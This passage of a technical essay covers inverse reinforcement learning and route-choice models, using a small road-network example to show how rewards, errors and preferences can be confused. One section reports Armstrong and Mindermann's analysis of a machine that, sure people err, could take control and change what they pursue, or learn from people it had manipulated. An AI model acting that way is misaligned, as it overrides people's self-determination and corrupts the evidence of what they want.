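Suppose the city closes the link from B to D. This removes one route but doesn't change the differences between the other routes' totals. Under every reward that fits the original data, ABCD's total is still 0.1 higher than ACD's, so each of these rewards predicts that 52.5% of drivers will now take ABCD. For questions of this kind, the observer can use any of them.

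Roadworks that add two minutes between B and C are different because they change travel time without changing hills. The share of ABCD falls from 37.8% to 28.9% if drivers mind time, but stays at 37.8% if they mind only hills and lights. We can't tell from data collected before the roadworks which will happen.

Potential shaping can also cause wrong predictions when an action's destination changes. Suppose engineers rebuild the junction at B so that the exit to C now leads to D, still in one minute and without a light. For the drivers who care only about minutes and lights, this exit is worth −0.2 and the other −1.5, so 78.6% take it. An observer who had settled on the second group's rewards and stored them by exit would compare −1.2 with −2.0 and predict 69.0%. The prediction is wrong because the stored −1.2 still includes a penalty for descending to C, although the exit no longer goes there.

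An observer who stored a weight for net climb would avoid this mistake. The rebuilt exit descends 10 metres instead of 20, so its reward becomes −0.7, which is again 1.3 higher than −2.0. When the endpoints are fixed, a wrong weight on net climb causes no error as long as the observer recalculates the feature for the new road. The wrong weight would matter if drivers could choose between destinations at different heights or decide not to travel.

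### Extra information that separates rewards

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one option at each place. Kang calls this an anchor action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor was to replace the engine, whose cost formed part of the model's specification. The method uses the formula for compatible rewards, solved for v:

v(s) = r(s,s′) + γv(s′) − α ln p(s′|s).

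If the observer knows the reward of one move from each place and how often drivers choose it, they can calculate all the values from this equation, and then the remaining rewards from the values. In the example, suppose the observer knows that C→D is worth −1.0, B→D −1.5 and A→C −1.3. Then v(C) = −1.0, v(B) = −1.5 + 0.854 = −0.646 and v(A) = −2.3 + 1.073 = −1.227. The formula for compatible rewards then gives the correct rewards of −1.0 for A→B and −0.2 for B→C.

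This requires a lot of prior knowledge, since the observer had to know three rewards to learn two. In practice, researchers often set the anchor's reward to zero. Kang describes this as "a normalization, not a restriction", which is correct in that the model can still represent any behaviour. But the other estimated rewards are then correct only if the anchor's true reward is zero. With the three known rewards set to zero, the estimate for B→C becomes +0.3, which would mean that drivers enjoy that road.

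Another approach assumes that the reward depends only on the place, not on the move. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish recorded moves from the model's own moves and splits its score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that this split recovers the true reward up to a constant when the true reward depends only on the place, each move's outcome is certain, drivers' moves link the places closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. The example violates the first condition because minutes and lights belong to links. A reward for each place can still fit the shares perfectly, but only if it is +0.1 for B and +0.3 for C, which wrongly implies that drivers like visiting both places.

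Observing the same drivers on two networks can determine a reward without any other reward being known. Before the junction at B was rebuilt, the log-odds of taking the first exit were 0.3, which included the reward for driving on from C to D. Afterwards they were 1.3 and did not include it. If the rewards of the two exits did not change, the reward for C→D must be 0.3 − 1.3 = −1.0, which is its true value. This leaves two undetermined rewards instead of three. Determining those would require changes elsewhere in the network. The changes must alter where a move leads, because closing a road gives no information about potentials. Real construction projects also tend to change travel times, which makes it hard to argue that each exit kept its old reward.

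Differences in patience could serve the same purpose. At B, the log-odds of going through C are r(B→C) − r(B→D) + γr(C→D), or 0.3 when γ = 1. If a second group had the same rewards but γ = 0.9, its log-odds would be 0.4. Dividing the difference in log-odds, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, by the difference in γ, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, again gives −1.0 for r(C→D). This requires two groups that differ only in patience and an observer who knows both discount factors.

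The observer usually doesn't know the discount factor γ. If each link can have its own reward, every γ fits the data, because the formula for compatible rewards works for any value. Limiting the rewards to a few features helps only if there are enough routes. In the example, γ = 0.9 with weights of −0.152 per minute and −0.376 per light gives exactly the same route shares as γ = 1 with the true weights. The shares of three routes provide only two independent numbers, which is too few to determine two weights and a discount factor.

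### Preferences and beliefs

All these methods assume that drivers know the roads as well as the observer does. Rawat and Rust describe structural estimation as an attempt to infer both preferences and beliefs from behaviour. Kang's theorem on anchor actions takes beliefs as given, assuming that the observer knows the probabilities of where each move leads and that the agent plans with the same probabilities. A driver's most important beliefs are about travel times.

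Suppose drivers remember old roadworks and think that B→C takes three minutes when it takes one. To them ABCD is worth −2.6, so 32.0% take ABD, 39.1% take ACD and 28.9% take ABCD. An observer who uses the actual times still estimates −0.2 per minute, because the comparison between ABD and ACD does not involve B→C. The log-odds of ABCD against ACD are −0.3. The observer attributes −0.4 to ABCD's two extra minutes, which leaves 0.1 for avoiding the light. The model fits perfectly, but the estimated weight of a light is −0.1 instead of −0.5.

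The two explanations lead to different policies. If a navigation app showed the correct time, the share of ABCD would rise from 28.9% to 37.8%. The observer's model predicts no change because it assumes drivers already know the time.

Mistakes that affect all roads in the same proportion rescale the estimated weight of a minute. If drivers overestimate every travel time by a quarter, the estimated weight is −0.25, and a light appears equivalent to 2 minutes of travel instead of 2.5. The model multiplies each believed time by the weight of a minute, and the observer can estimate only the product from routes. To separate the two, the observer needs information about the beliefs themselves, such as a survey or the times that an app displayed before each trip.

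### Reporting a set or choosing one reward

If the data fit more than one reward, an observer can report all the rewards that fit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people of different skill. For each person, the analyst sets a limit on how far that person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible total reward, and keeps only the rewards under which everybody stays within their limit. The method doesn't model how people make errors.

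In the example, let the penalties for a minute and a light add up to 1, which fixes the scale. One driver always takes ACD and another always takes ABCD, and the analyst assumes that neither loses more than 0.2. ABCD takes two minutes more than ACD but avoids a light, so the penalty for a light and twice the penalty for a minute can differ by at most 0.2. The penalty for a light must then be between 1.5 and 2.75 times the penalty for a minute. This range contains the true ratio of 2.5, and the analyst did not need a softmax rule or a Gumbel distribution to find it.

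Adding people can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if a new person makes moves that nobody made before and has a small enough declared limit. They also show that people who are all far from optimal can together reveal which rewards make the best behaviour optimal, provided their behaviour is varied enough. In cases they constructed, the error of a maximum-entropy estimator stayed fixed, while the guaranteed error of their own method could be made as small as desired.

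These results hold only if the declared limits are large enough. In the example, a limit of 0.1 would have been too small, because the driver on ACD loses 0.14 on the same scale. The range would then have been 1.73 to 2.33 minutes per light, which excludes the true value. The analyst could not have detected the error from the data, because the set would not have been empty.

Belomestny and colleagues choose one reward from the compatible set by taking the one with the smallest average square, weighting each move by how often the expert makes it. Their theory assumes γ below 1, but the same rule works in the example. The table compares the reward it selects with two of the earlier solutions. All four columns of rewards predict the same route shares.

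| Link | True reward | Three rewards set to zero | Reward depends on the place | Smallest average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.001 |
| A→C | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| B→C | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.103 |
| B→D | −1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.142 |
| C→D | −1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.055 |

The least-squares rule removes everything the routes have in common, including the burden of driving, so the two moves out of A have rewards of almost zero even though they take four or five minutes. But the rule gives the observer a definite target that can be estimated reliably. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the projection that selects the reward magnifies errors in the estimated choice probabilities by at most a logarithmic factor. They present the selected reward as a "canonical representative" of the compatible rewards and do not claim that it is the expert's own.

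In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prefer simple rewards. They study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own potential. One of their rules selects the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the end of the horizon and extends a period backwards while one constant reward can explain the choices, then starts a new period when none can. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time.

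Their other rule selects the reward that needs the fewest features, without requiring a list of features in advance. If the rewards at each time form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is its rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of its singular values, a standard substitute that is easier to compute.

Choosing the simplest explanation is reasonable when the analyst has grounds to expect a simple one, for example because drivers' priorities shift only at rush hour. But simplicity doesn't always favour one explanation over another. In the example with hills, one explanation uses minutes and lights and another uses uphill metres and lights. Both need two features, but they predict different effects from roadworks.

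### What a posterior says about undetermined weights

A Bayesian observer doesn't have to choose one reward, but the posterior can give a false impression of what the data contain. Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior is proportional to the prior. If the prior for the weight of net climb is independent of the other weights, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior, however many trips are observed.

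The effect is harder to notice when the data determine only a combination of weights. Suppose the priors for the weights of a minute and an uphill metre are independent and normal with mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.02. Unlimited data determine only that the first weight plus ten times the second is −0.2. The priors make the posterior split this total equally, with means of −0.1 per minute and −0.01 per uphill metre. The standard deviation for a minute falls from 0.2 to 0.14, so the observer seems to have learned that drivers mind both travel time and climbing.

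The equal split comes from the prior. If the prior standard deviation for an uphill metre is changed to 0.005, the same data give a mean weight of −0.188 per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The observer then seems fairly sure that drivers care about time and hardly at all about hills. Refitting the model with a different prior reveals the problem, because with this much data a well-determined weight would not change.

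Real features are rarely exact multiples of each other, so the likelihood is more often nearly flat than completely flat. The two features that Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used in Fortaleza, distance and average travel time, probably rise together on most pairs of sensors. The less often the shortest and fastest paths differ, the more the estimates of the separate weights depend on the prior.

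## How the driver's reward differs from the observer's estimate

Suppose the observer has resolved these ambiguities and knows that a minute is worth −0.2 and a light −0.5. The observer still can't know what a trip was worth to the driver who made it, because on the random-utility view the driver knows the value of ε for every available move, while the observer knows only its distribution.

Only the observer divides the reward into r and ε. The driver sees one overall value for each road, and how much of that value counts as hidden depends on what the observer has recorded.

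Each choice gives the observer some information about ε. Going straight from B to D is worse by 0.3 on the recorded features, so a driver who does it must have private reasons worth more than 0.3, which is equivalent to 1.5 minutes of driving.

### The hidden part of a chosen move

The Hotz–Miller shortcut relied on a selection effect: hidden parts average zero over all the moves on offer, but −α ln p over the moves that drivers choose. This formula follows from the derivation of the softmax rule, in which the density for option i being the best with a total of x was the density of the best total at x, multiplied by pᵢ. Since pᵢ does not depend on x, the best total has the same distribution whichever option is best, and its average is always the log-sum L. When option i is the best, this average must equal qᵢ plus the average hidden part of option i. Therefore

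average of εᵢ among drivers who choose i = L − qᵢ = −α ln pᵢ,

where the last step uses the softmax rule in the form pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − L)/α). Kang derives the same formula by comparing an option with the best of its rivals.

At B, with α = 1, the averages are as follows.

| Choice at B | Total on recorded features | Average hidden part | Average total for the driver | Average total on the other road |
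|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through C | −1.200 | 0.554 | −0.646 | −2.133 |
| Straight to D | −1.500 | 0.854 | −0.646 | −1.948 |

Drivers who go straight to D and drivers who go through C are equally well off on average, although the observer estimates that the first group is worse off by 0.3. Moving the first group to the road through C would lower their reward by 1.303 on average, equivalent to 6.5 minutes of driving, whereas the observer would predict a gain of 0.3 each from the recorded features. These drivers tend to have reasons to avoid C as well as reasons to like the direct road.

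The average of −α ln pᵢ over all drivers at a junction is −α Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is α times the entropy of the choice. The entropy is 0.642 at A and 0.682 at B, and 65.8% of drivers pass through B, so the hidden parts add 0.642 + 0.658 × 0.682 = 1.091 to the average trip's reward. This sum is also the entropy of the three route shares. It raises the average reward from −2.318 on the recorded features alone to −1.227 for the driver, a difference equivalent to 5.5 minutes.

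Recording more features could reduce this gap, but observing more trips would not. The gap approaches zero as drivers concentrate on one route. With three routes it can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.099, so here it is close to its maximum. The gap also depends on the convention that hidden parts average zero. If every driver got an extra 0.5 on every route, the gap would grow by 0.5 without changing the route shares.

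### Opposite advice from the same routes

Economists estimate preferences partly to judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust cite a model of Denmark's car market that predicted most citizens would benefit from a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel. In the road example, such a judgement depends on whether the hidden part is a reward or an error.

Suppose the city can put every driver on ABCD, the best route on the recorded features, without slowing the traffic there. Suppose also that drivers compare complete routes before leaving home, with a separate Gumbel draw for each route. The draw is either a private reward or a misjudgement, which affects the driver's choice but not the quality of the trip. Both versions give the same route shares with the same weights. (Errors at each junction would imply different weights, because drivers would not plan by the log-sum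 recursion.)

| What the draws are | Average reward when drivers choose | Average reward if all take ABCD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private rewards | −1.227 | −2.200 | −0.973 |
| Misjudgements | −2.318 | −2.200 | +0.118 |

If the draws are private rewards, their average on ABCD is zero once everyone has to take it. The average driver then loses 0.973, equivalent to 4.9 minutes per trip. This loss equals −ln 0.378, where 0.378 is the share of drivers who would have chosen ABCD anyway. The other 62.2% bear the whole loss, an average of 7.8 minutes each. If the draws are misjudgements, the average driver gains 0.118, or 0.6 minutes.

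The possible loss is eight times the possible gain, so a planner who must either impose ABCD or leave drivers alone should impose it only if the probability that the draws are private rewards is below 11%. Recorded trips can't change that probability, because both versions give every trip the same likelihood. Kang's equivalence theorem establishes a similar result for choices at junctions. Recommending ABCD is safer than imposing it, because drivers with good private reasons can ignore the advice.

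Some drivers may have no settled trade-off between minutes and lights. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people who first rule out any option that another option beats, then choose among the rest by some other criterion, often partly at random. Both ACD and ABCD would remain, because one is faster and the other has no lights. A driver who alternates between them makes no mistake and has no private information, and neither route is better for that driver. Such preferences can't explain trips along ABD, because ACD beats it.

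### A dispute over drug insurance

Economists have disagreed in this way about Medicare Part D, where older Americans choose among private insurance plans for prescription drugs. In 2011, Abaluck and Gruber argued that many people chose badly, and that limiting their choice to the three plans with the lowest average cost would probably have made them better off. They estimated that mistakes in 2006 cost people the equivalent of 27% of their spending on premiums and drugs.

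Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015) repeated the analysis in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?* and found that just over two thirds of the estimated loss came from treating the logit model's random terms as mistakes. They also tested the choices without assuming a formula for the reward, by checking whether another plan was at least as good in every respect. When the test allowed for people valuing an insurer's brand, 79% of choices from 2006 to 2010 passed.

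In the road example, only ABD fails this test, so 72% of trips pass. But the pass rate doesn't measure how many drivers chose well. If the hidden parts are private rewards, every trip was the driver's best option, including those on ABD. If they are misjudgements, the drivers on ACD chose the wrong route but still pass.

Ketcham and colleagues then added meaningless attributes to the plans. According to the estimated model, people would pay about as much for these as for most of the financial attributes that Abaluck and Gruber had cited as evidence of mistakes. Sensible choices can look like errors when a model leaves out something people care about.

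In *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2019) tried to divide the random term into preferences and mistakes. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from hedonic utility, the satisfaction a person gets from it. Their model contains several types of buyer, one of which must follow rules of rational choice, such as giving a dollar of premium the same weight as a dollar of expected drug costs. They assume that the other types want the same things but may be confused. They found that poor choices caused small losses on average, and larger ones among people with dementia or depression. Simplifying the menu of plans would help some people and harm others, with a small average benefit. These results depend on the rules that define the rational type and on the assumption that confused buyers share its preferences.

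### Whether simplicity can separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioural data can remove the need for such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. Their observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and wants to recover both the reward and the planner.

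For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. A driver who always takes ABCD may dislike delays and lights and plan well, may enjoy them and always choose the worst route, or may care about nothing and follow a habit. Watching the driver on a rebuilt network could tell the observer more when the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, but it need not help here, because the unknown planner could produce any behaviour on the new network too. Whatever someone trying to help the driver does, some possible reward makes the shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

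Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not recover the person's reward. They measure the complexity of an explanation, which pairs a planner with a reward, by the length of the shortest program that generates both. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into a trivial pair, such as a reward of zero with a planner that always carries out that behaviour, or a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. These trivial pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little to the program and leaves behaviour unchanged, but it reverses every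 preference. The proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short.

They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about what is irrational, and their judgements vary between cultures and with the order in which questions are asked.

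This conjecture is open to doubt. If people do pursue goals with particular limitations, a reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The trivial explanations contain the whole behaviour, so the shortest program that produces them might contain the reasonable explanation. Physicists could also replace their laws with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

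The reversed preferences are harder to dismiss. An observer who wants only to predict behaviour can ignore them, but one who wants to help drivers needs to know whether they like or dislike lights. A difference of a few symbols in program length is a poor basis for deciding that. Assuming that drivers dislike delays solves the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann say the observer needs this kind of assumption. They call it normative because it concerns what people want or what counts as rational, and observation alone can't establish it. In their view, people can infer each other's goals, and often agree about them, because they share such assumptions.

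The softmax rule is another assumption of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to choose well and whose average shortfall disappears over time. Without further assumptions, an observer can generally learn only which action the agent prefers in each state. Assuming the softmax rule also lets the observer bound the error in the estimated rewards. But following the rule perfectly requires knowing the exact value of every action, and people do not have that knowledge.

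Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases and goals together, as Rohin Shah discussed in an interview with Filan (2020). Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising method that starts with a planner close to the softmax rule and adapts it to the data. The initial planner then serves as a normative assumption.

### Evidence beyond the route shares

With assumptions like these, an observer can gather evidence about how much of the variation is error, for example by recording more features. If new features account for half the variance of the hidden part, and the observer keeps α = 1 as the unit, the estimated weights grow from −0.2 and −0.5 to about −0.28 and −0.71. But a feature, such as a misleading road sign, can predict drivers' choices without being something they value.

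A strike on the London Underground provided better evidence of error. It forced many commuters to try new routes, and Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) found in *The benefits of forced experimentation* that some kept them afterwards. Commuters with good private reasons for their old routes would have gone back to them. The effect was stronger where the Underground map was more distorted, which suggests that commuters had been relying on poor information. The economists consider search costs an unlikely explanation and conclude that people normally experiment too little. Commuters who returned to their old routes may have had good reasons, so the study does not imply that all variety in routes is error.

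An observer could also have a driver repeat a choice under fixed conditions. In a simulator, the driver can face the same two routes many times with no school run or street market to consider. Someone who keeps switching is probably making errors or has no settled preference. Consistent choices are harder to interpret because people can repeat a mistake, as the Underground commuters did day after day.

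Another option is to compare experts with other people, which works only if the experts are well informed and share everyone else's preferences. Keane and colleagues describe a study that used pharmacists' purchases of aspirin to estimate what informed buyers want. Taxi drivers could serve as the experts in a study of driving, but they may value time differently from other drivers.

Observers can also ask drivers for their reasons, or show them the alternatives afterwards and ask whether they regret their choice. A driver on ACD who sees the figures for ABCD and wishes they had taken it probably made a mistake, while one who mentions a child to drop off probably did not. Both inferences assume that people know their reasons and report them accurately, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument.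 A person's other values may help to check their answer. For example, a driver who changed jobs to be home for dinner probably minds delays in the evening. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour.

Seeing how someone reached a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. She makes the same move in both cases but uses different information to choose it. Similarly, a navigation app's log could show whether a driver compared ABCD with ACD before setting out. The observer would still have to interpret the log, just as someone who could see inside Alice's brain would have to work out which signals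 represent her cards.

### Machines that learn preferences from behaviour

Bajgar and colleagues relate their method to three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019 for beneficial AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning puts these principles into practice, with the prior representing the initial uncertainty.

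With enough data, a machine that uses the error-based likelihood could estimate the weights with high confidence and still be wrong about whether to overrule a driver. It also needs to account for uncertainty about whether the hidden part is error or private reward. If it assigns a probability of only 20% to private rewards, the expected effect of imposing ABCD is 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.973 = −0.100, so it should leave drivers alone.

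A machine that is confident people make errors has a reason to take control. Armstrong and Mindermann model a machine that can either leave a person alone or change them so that they perfectly pursue a reward it chooses. If the person falls short of their own best outcome, the machine can increase the reward it expects for them by making them perfectly rational. It may expect even more from changing what they pursue. If it gives a small probability to the changed person's goal being what they really want, it can choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy, and the large reward may outweigh the low probability. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet include the value of a person's self-determination.

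A machine that influences behaviour also affects the data it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Similarly, a navigation app that steered everyone onto ABCD and then learned from those trips would infer that drivers dislike lights far more than they do.

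## What happens when the hidden part is not independent noise

An observer can misread the data even when no app steers the drivers. The formula for route shares assumes that each hidden part is a Gumbel draw, independent of the recorded features and of the hidden parts of other moves and trips. Real hidden parts violate all of these conditions.

The table shows the consequences in the example. In each row, the observer has unlimited data and fits the standard model with α = γ = 1. The true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per light, either for every driver or on average across drivers.

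| What the model leaves out | Estimated weight per minute | Estimated weight per light |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Drivers see two parallel links from C to D as one road | +0.49 | +0.89 |
| B→C is a quiet road, which is worth 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Half the drivers mind only minutes and half mind only lights | −0.26 | −0.66 |
| Drivers have reasons to use or avoid C→D that last all trip | −0.01 | −0.12 |
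| Half the drivers can't take longer than 10 minutes | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| The camera at C misses one car in five | +0.26 | +0.42 |

Every row fits the recorded route shares perfectly, because two weights are enough to match three shares. On a larger network, the observer might be able to tell from a poor fit that something is wrong.

### Overlapping routes

Suppose the map shows a service road running beside the main road from C to D. Both take five minutes and have no lights, and drivers think of them as one road. The model gives each link its own hidden part, so it counts two versions of ACD and two of ABCD. The predicted share of ABD falls from 28.0% to 16.3%, although ABD has not changed.

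If drivers ignore the distinction, ABD keeps its 28.0% share and each version of ACD gets 17.1%. ABD has as many lights as ACD and takes a minute longer, so the model can fit ABD's larger share only by giving travel time a positive weight, as if drivers enjoyed the extra minute. The estimated weight is ln(0.280/0.171), or +0.49 per minute.

Routes that partly overlap cause a milder version of the problem. If a street market makes A→B attractive today, it raises the value of both ABD and ABCD, but the standard model treats the hidden parts of the two routes' rewards as independent.

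Tran and colleagues list several remedies, including path-size corrections. A common version gives each route a size by adding up, over its links,

(link's share of the route's minutes) / (number of routes that use the link).

The observer then adds the logarithm of this size to the route's total reward. A route that shares no links has a size of 1 and receives no penalty. On the original network, the sizes are 0.75 for ABD, 0.72 for ACD and 0.55 for ABCD, which raises the share of ABD to 31.7%. Adding the service road lowers that share to 22.0%, because the two links from C to D have different names, so the formula counts them as separate roads. Counting them as one gives 27.9%. The correction also requires a list of routes, which recursive models were designed to avoid.

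Nested recursive logit, which Mai and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the recursion but lets the scale α differ between places:

v(s) = α(s) ln Σ exp([r(s,s′) + v(s′)]/α(s)).

A small α at C means drivers there see little difference between the two links beyond what the observer records, so having both links adds little value. With α(C) = 0.1 and α = 1 elsewhere, ABD's share is 26.6%, and it approaches 28.0% as α(C) shrinks to zero. A smaller α at B makes ABD and ABCD closer substitutes for each other than either is for ACD. These extra scales are hard to estimate. Drivers split equally between identical links whatever α(C) is, so the example's route shares can't determine both α(C) and the two weights.

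Another approach, perturbed utility route choice, replaces the hidden numbers with a convex penalty that discourages everyone from taking the same route. It sets the traffic on every link to maximise the total observed reward minus this penalty. Routes that share a link affect each other because they contribute to the same traffic total on that link.

Roboticists face the same problem because a robot arm can reach a cup along endless slight variations of one path. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule that divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, including itself. Two identical trajectories therefore share the probability that one would have received. If similarity counts only exact matches in minutes and lights, adding the service road leaves ABD at 28.0%. For continuous movements, similarity declines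 smoothly as the features become more different.

Bobu and colleagues tested the similarity rule on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one path on each side, both equally long, 47.5% of participants chose the left one. Another group saw three equally long paths on the right. The softmax rule predicts that the left path's share will fall to 23%, while the similarity rule predicts no change. Of the 37 participants in this group, 41% chose left. This is good evidence against the softmax rule in this setting, but the sample is too small to show that the similarity rule is exact. Participants also preferred one of the right-hand paths to the other two, which neither rule predicted.

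The left and right paths had the same length, so a similarity measure based only on length would have treated all four as one option. An observer of traffic also needs to describe where each route goes, even if drivers don't care about location in itself. Otherwise, two equally fast routes through opposite ends of a city would count as duplicates.

Ignoring similarity also affects how much an observer learns from each trajectory. Under the softmax rule, a trajectory with many close alternatives provides weaker evidence about the reward than an isolated one. Using a robot arm, Bobu and colleagues found that the similarity rule usually made estimates from a single demonstration less dependent on which alternatives the computer sampled. When they pooled demonstrations from 12 people, however, the softmax estimates were more consistent. They attribute this to a few isolated demonstrations dominating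 those estimates, which can be consistent without being accurate.

### Factors that nobody recorded

Suppose B→C is a quiet road and every driver values the quiet at 0.3. The total reward of ABCD rises from −2.2 to −1.9, and its share rises from 37.8% to 45.1%. An observer who doesn't record road noise still estimates −0.2 per minute, because neither ABD nor ACD uses the quiet road. But ABCD is also the only route without a light, so the observer attributes its extra popularity to the missing light and estimates −0.8 per light instead of −0.5.

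More data will not help and will only make the observer more confident in −0.8. In the model, hidden parts vary from trip to trip and average out, but the quiet road is quiet for everyone on every trip. If the city then removed the light between A and C, the observer would predict that 49% of drivers take ACD, but only 42% would.

Economists call this problem endogeneity, and Tran and colleagues list dealing with it among the conditions for interpreting logit weights as preferences. The problem is probably common on real roads, since lights tend to be where traffic is heavy and noisy. The obvious remedy is to record traffic noise as well. But in the example the observer can't separate quiet from lights, just as they can't separate minutes from uphill metres, so they also need data from other roads.

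A change in the lights alone would also reveal the penalty for a light. Suppose the light between A and C breaks for a month, drivers know about it, and the log-odds of ACD against ABCD rise from −0.4 to 0.1. The quiet road contributes the same amount before and after, so the increase of 0.5 is the true penalty.

### Drivers with different tastes

Suppose half the drivers have weights of −0.4 per minute and 0 per light, and the other half have weights of 0 per minute and −1 per light. The average weights are still −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per light.

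| Drivers | ABD | ACD | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind only minutes | 31.6% | 47.2% | 21.2% |
| Mind only lights | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Both groups together | 26.4% | 34.2% | 39.4% |

An observer who fits one set of weights to the combined shares gets −0.26 per minute and −0.66 per light. These weights match neither group's weights nor their averages. Under these weights, a driver would accept about two and a half minutes of delay to avoid a light, but half of the drivers would actually accept no delay and the other half would accept any amount.

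This matters when the network changes. If roadworks add five minutes between B and C, the pooled model predicts that ABCD's share will fall to 15%. The actual share would be 31%, because the drivers who mind only traffic lights would keep taking that route.

Repeated trips can reveal the two groups, but only if the observer can tell which trips belong to the same driver. If everyone had the pooled weights, 15.5% of drivers would take ABCD on both of two recorded trips. With two groups, 18.8% do, because a driver who has taken it once is more likely to be one who avoids lights.

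A mixed logit model makes use of this information. It assumes that tastes vary across the population with some distribution f, and gives a driver's recorded trips the probability

∫ [ Π P(route on trip t | β) ] f(β) dβ.

The product is inside the integral because the same β applies to all of a driver's trips. Multiplying after averaging would treat each trip as if it came from a new driver. This model takes more computation than the standard one because the observer has to solve the recursion for many values of β.

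A hierarchical model estimates the population's distribution and each driver's own weights together. If the observer already knows the two groups, a driver who takes ABCD three times in a row has a 95% probability of being in the group that minds lights. The estimate for a driver with only one recorded trip stays closer to the population average. The shape of the distribution also matters, because a single normal distribution centred on −0.2 and −0.5 would place many drivers between the two groups, where there are none.

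Drivers' habits can also change as they get to know a city. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier work on people's errors assumed a fixed policy. A newcomer who tries ABD only once may have been exploring, so it would be a mistake to treat that trip as evidence of a lasting preference.

### Reasons that last for a whole trip

The standard model excludes any private reason that a driver has across several junctions, such as running an errand, being in a hurry or having a passenger who gets carsick.

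Suppose that on half of all trips drivers have an errand that makes C→D worth an extra 1, and on the other half they have a reason to avoid C→D that makes it worth 1 less. The average effect on the reward is zero, but the share of trips on each route changes. Drivers take ABD on 12.5% of the trips with an errand and 51.4% of the others, or 32.0% overall. That is almost as much as the 32.3% for ACD, so the observer concludes that drivers barely mind ABD's extra minute.

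The observer can correct for this by adding the reason to the state. If there are two possible reasons and the reason stays the same throughout the trip, the observer solves the recursion once for each reason and averages the resulting probabilities. This works like a mixed model in which taste varies by trip instead of by driver.

Reasons that change along the way are harder to handle. If the hidden condition can take ten values and a trip has six decisions, there are a million possible sequences. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of independence over time restrictive and say that researchers adopted it for computational reasons. They cite a 2018 method by Reich that integrates over the hidden conditions recursively. With ten values, such a method can carry forward a probability for each value, which takes about 100 calculations per decision. Rawat and Rust say the recursive methods are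 still burdensome for estimation. Bayesian methods by Imai and colleagues and by Norets, both from 2009, instead sample the hidden conditions along with the weights.

Even with enough computing power, the observer has to decide which kind of dependence to model. A traveler's lasting tastes, reasons that apply to a whole trip, and road links shared between routes all make choices correlated, but they lead to different responses to a road closure. Tran and colleagues warn that a neural network can improve predictions without identifying the source of the correlation.

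### Routes the driver did not consider or could not take

The standard model gives every route some probability, so it treats a rarely used route as one that drivers dislike. But drivers may not know about the route or may be unable to take it.

Suppose half the drivers have to arrive within 10 minutes, which rules out ABCD. These drivers divide between ABD and ACD, and the overall share of ABCD halves to 18.9%. The ratio of ABD to ACD stays the same, so the estimated weight of a minute is still correct. But because so few drivers choose the route without lights, the observer concludes that drivers like lights, with a weight of +0.46 each.

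The constrained recursive logit of Tran, Mai and Hoang, which includes the time used so far in the state, can rule out routes that miss the deadline. A driver who reaches C directly has used four minutes and can still arrive at D in time, while one who comes through B has used six and can't. The model therefore assigns a value of minus infinity to being at C after six minutes, so drivers with a deadline never go from B to C.

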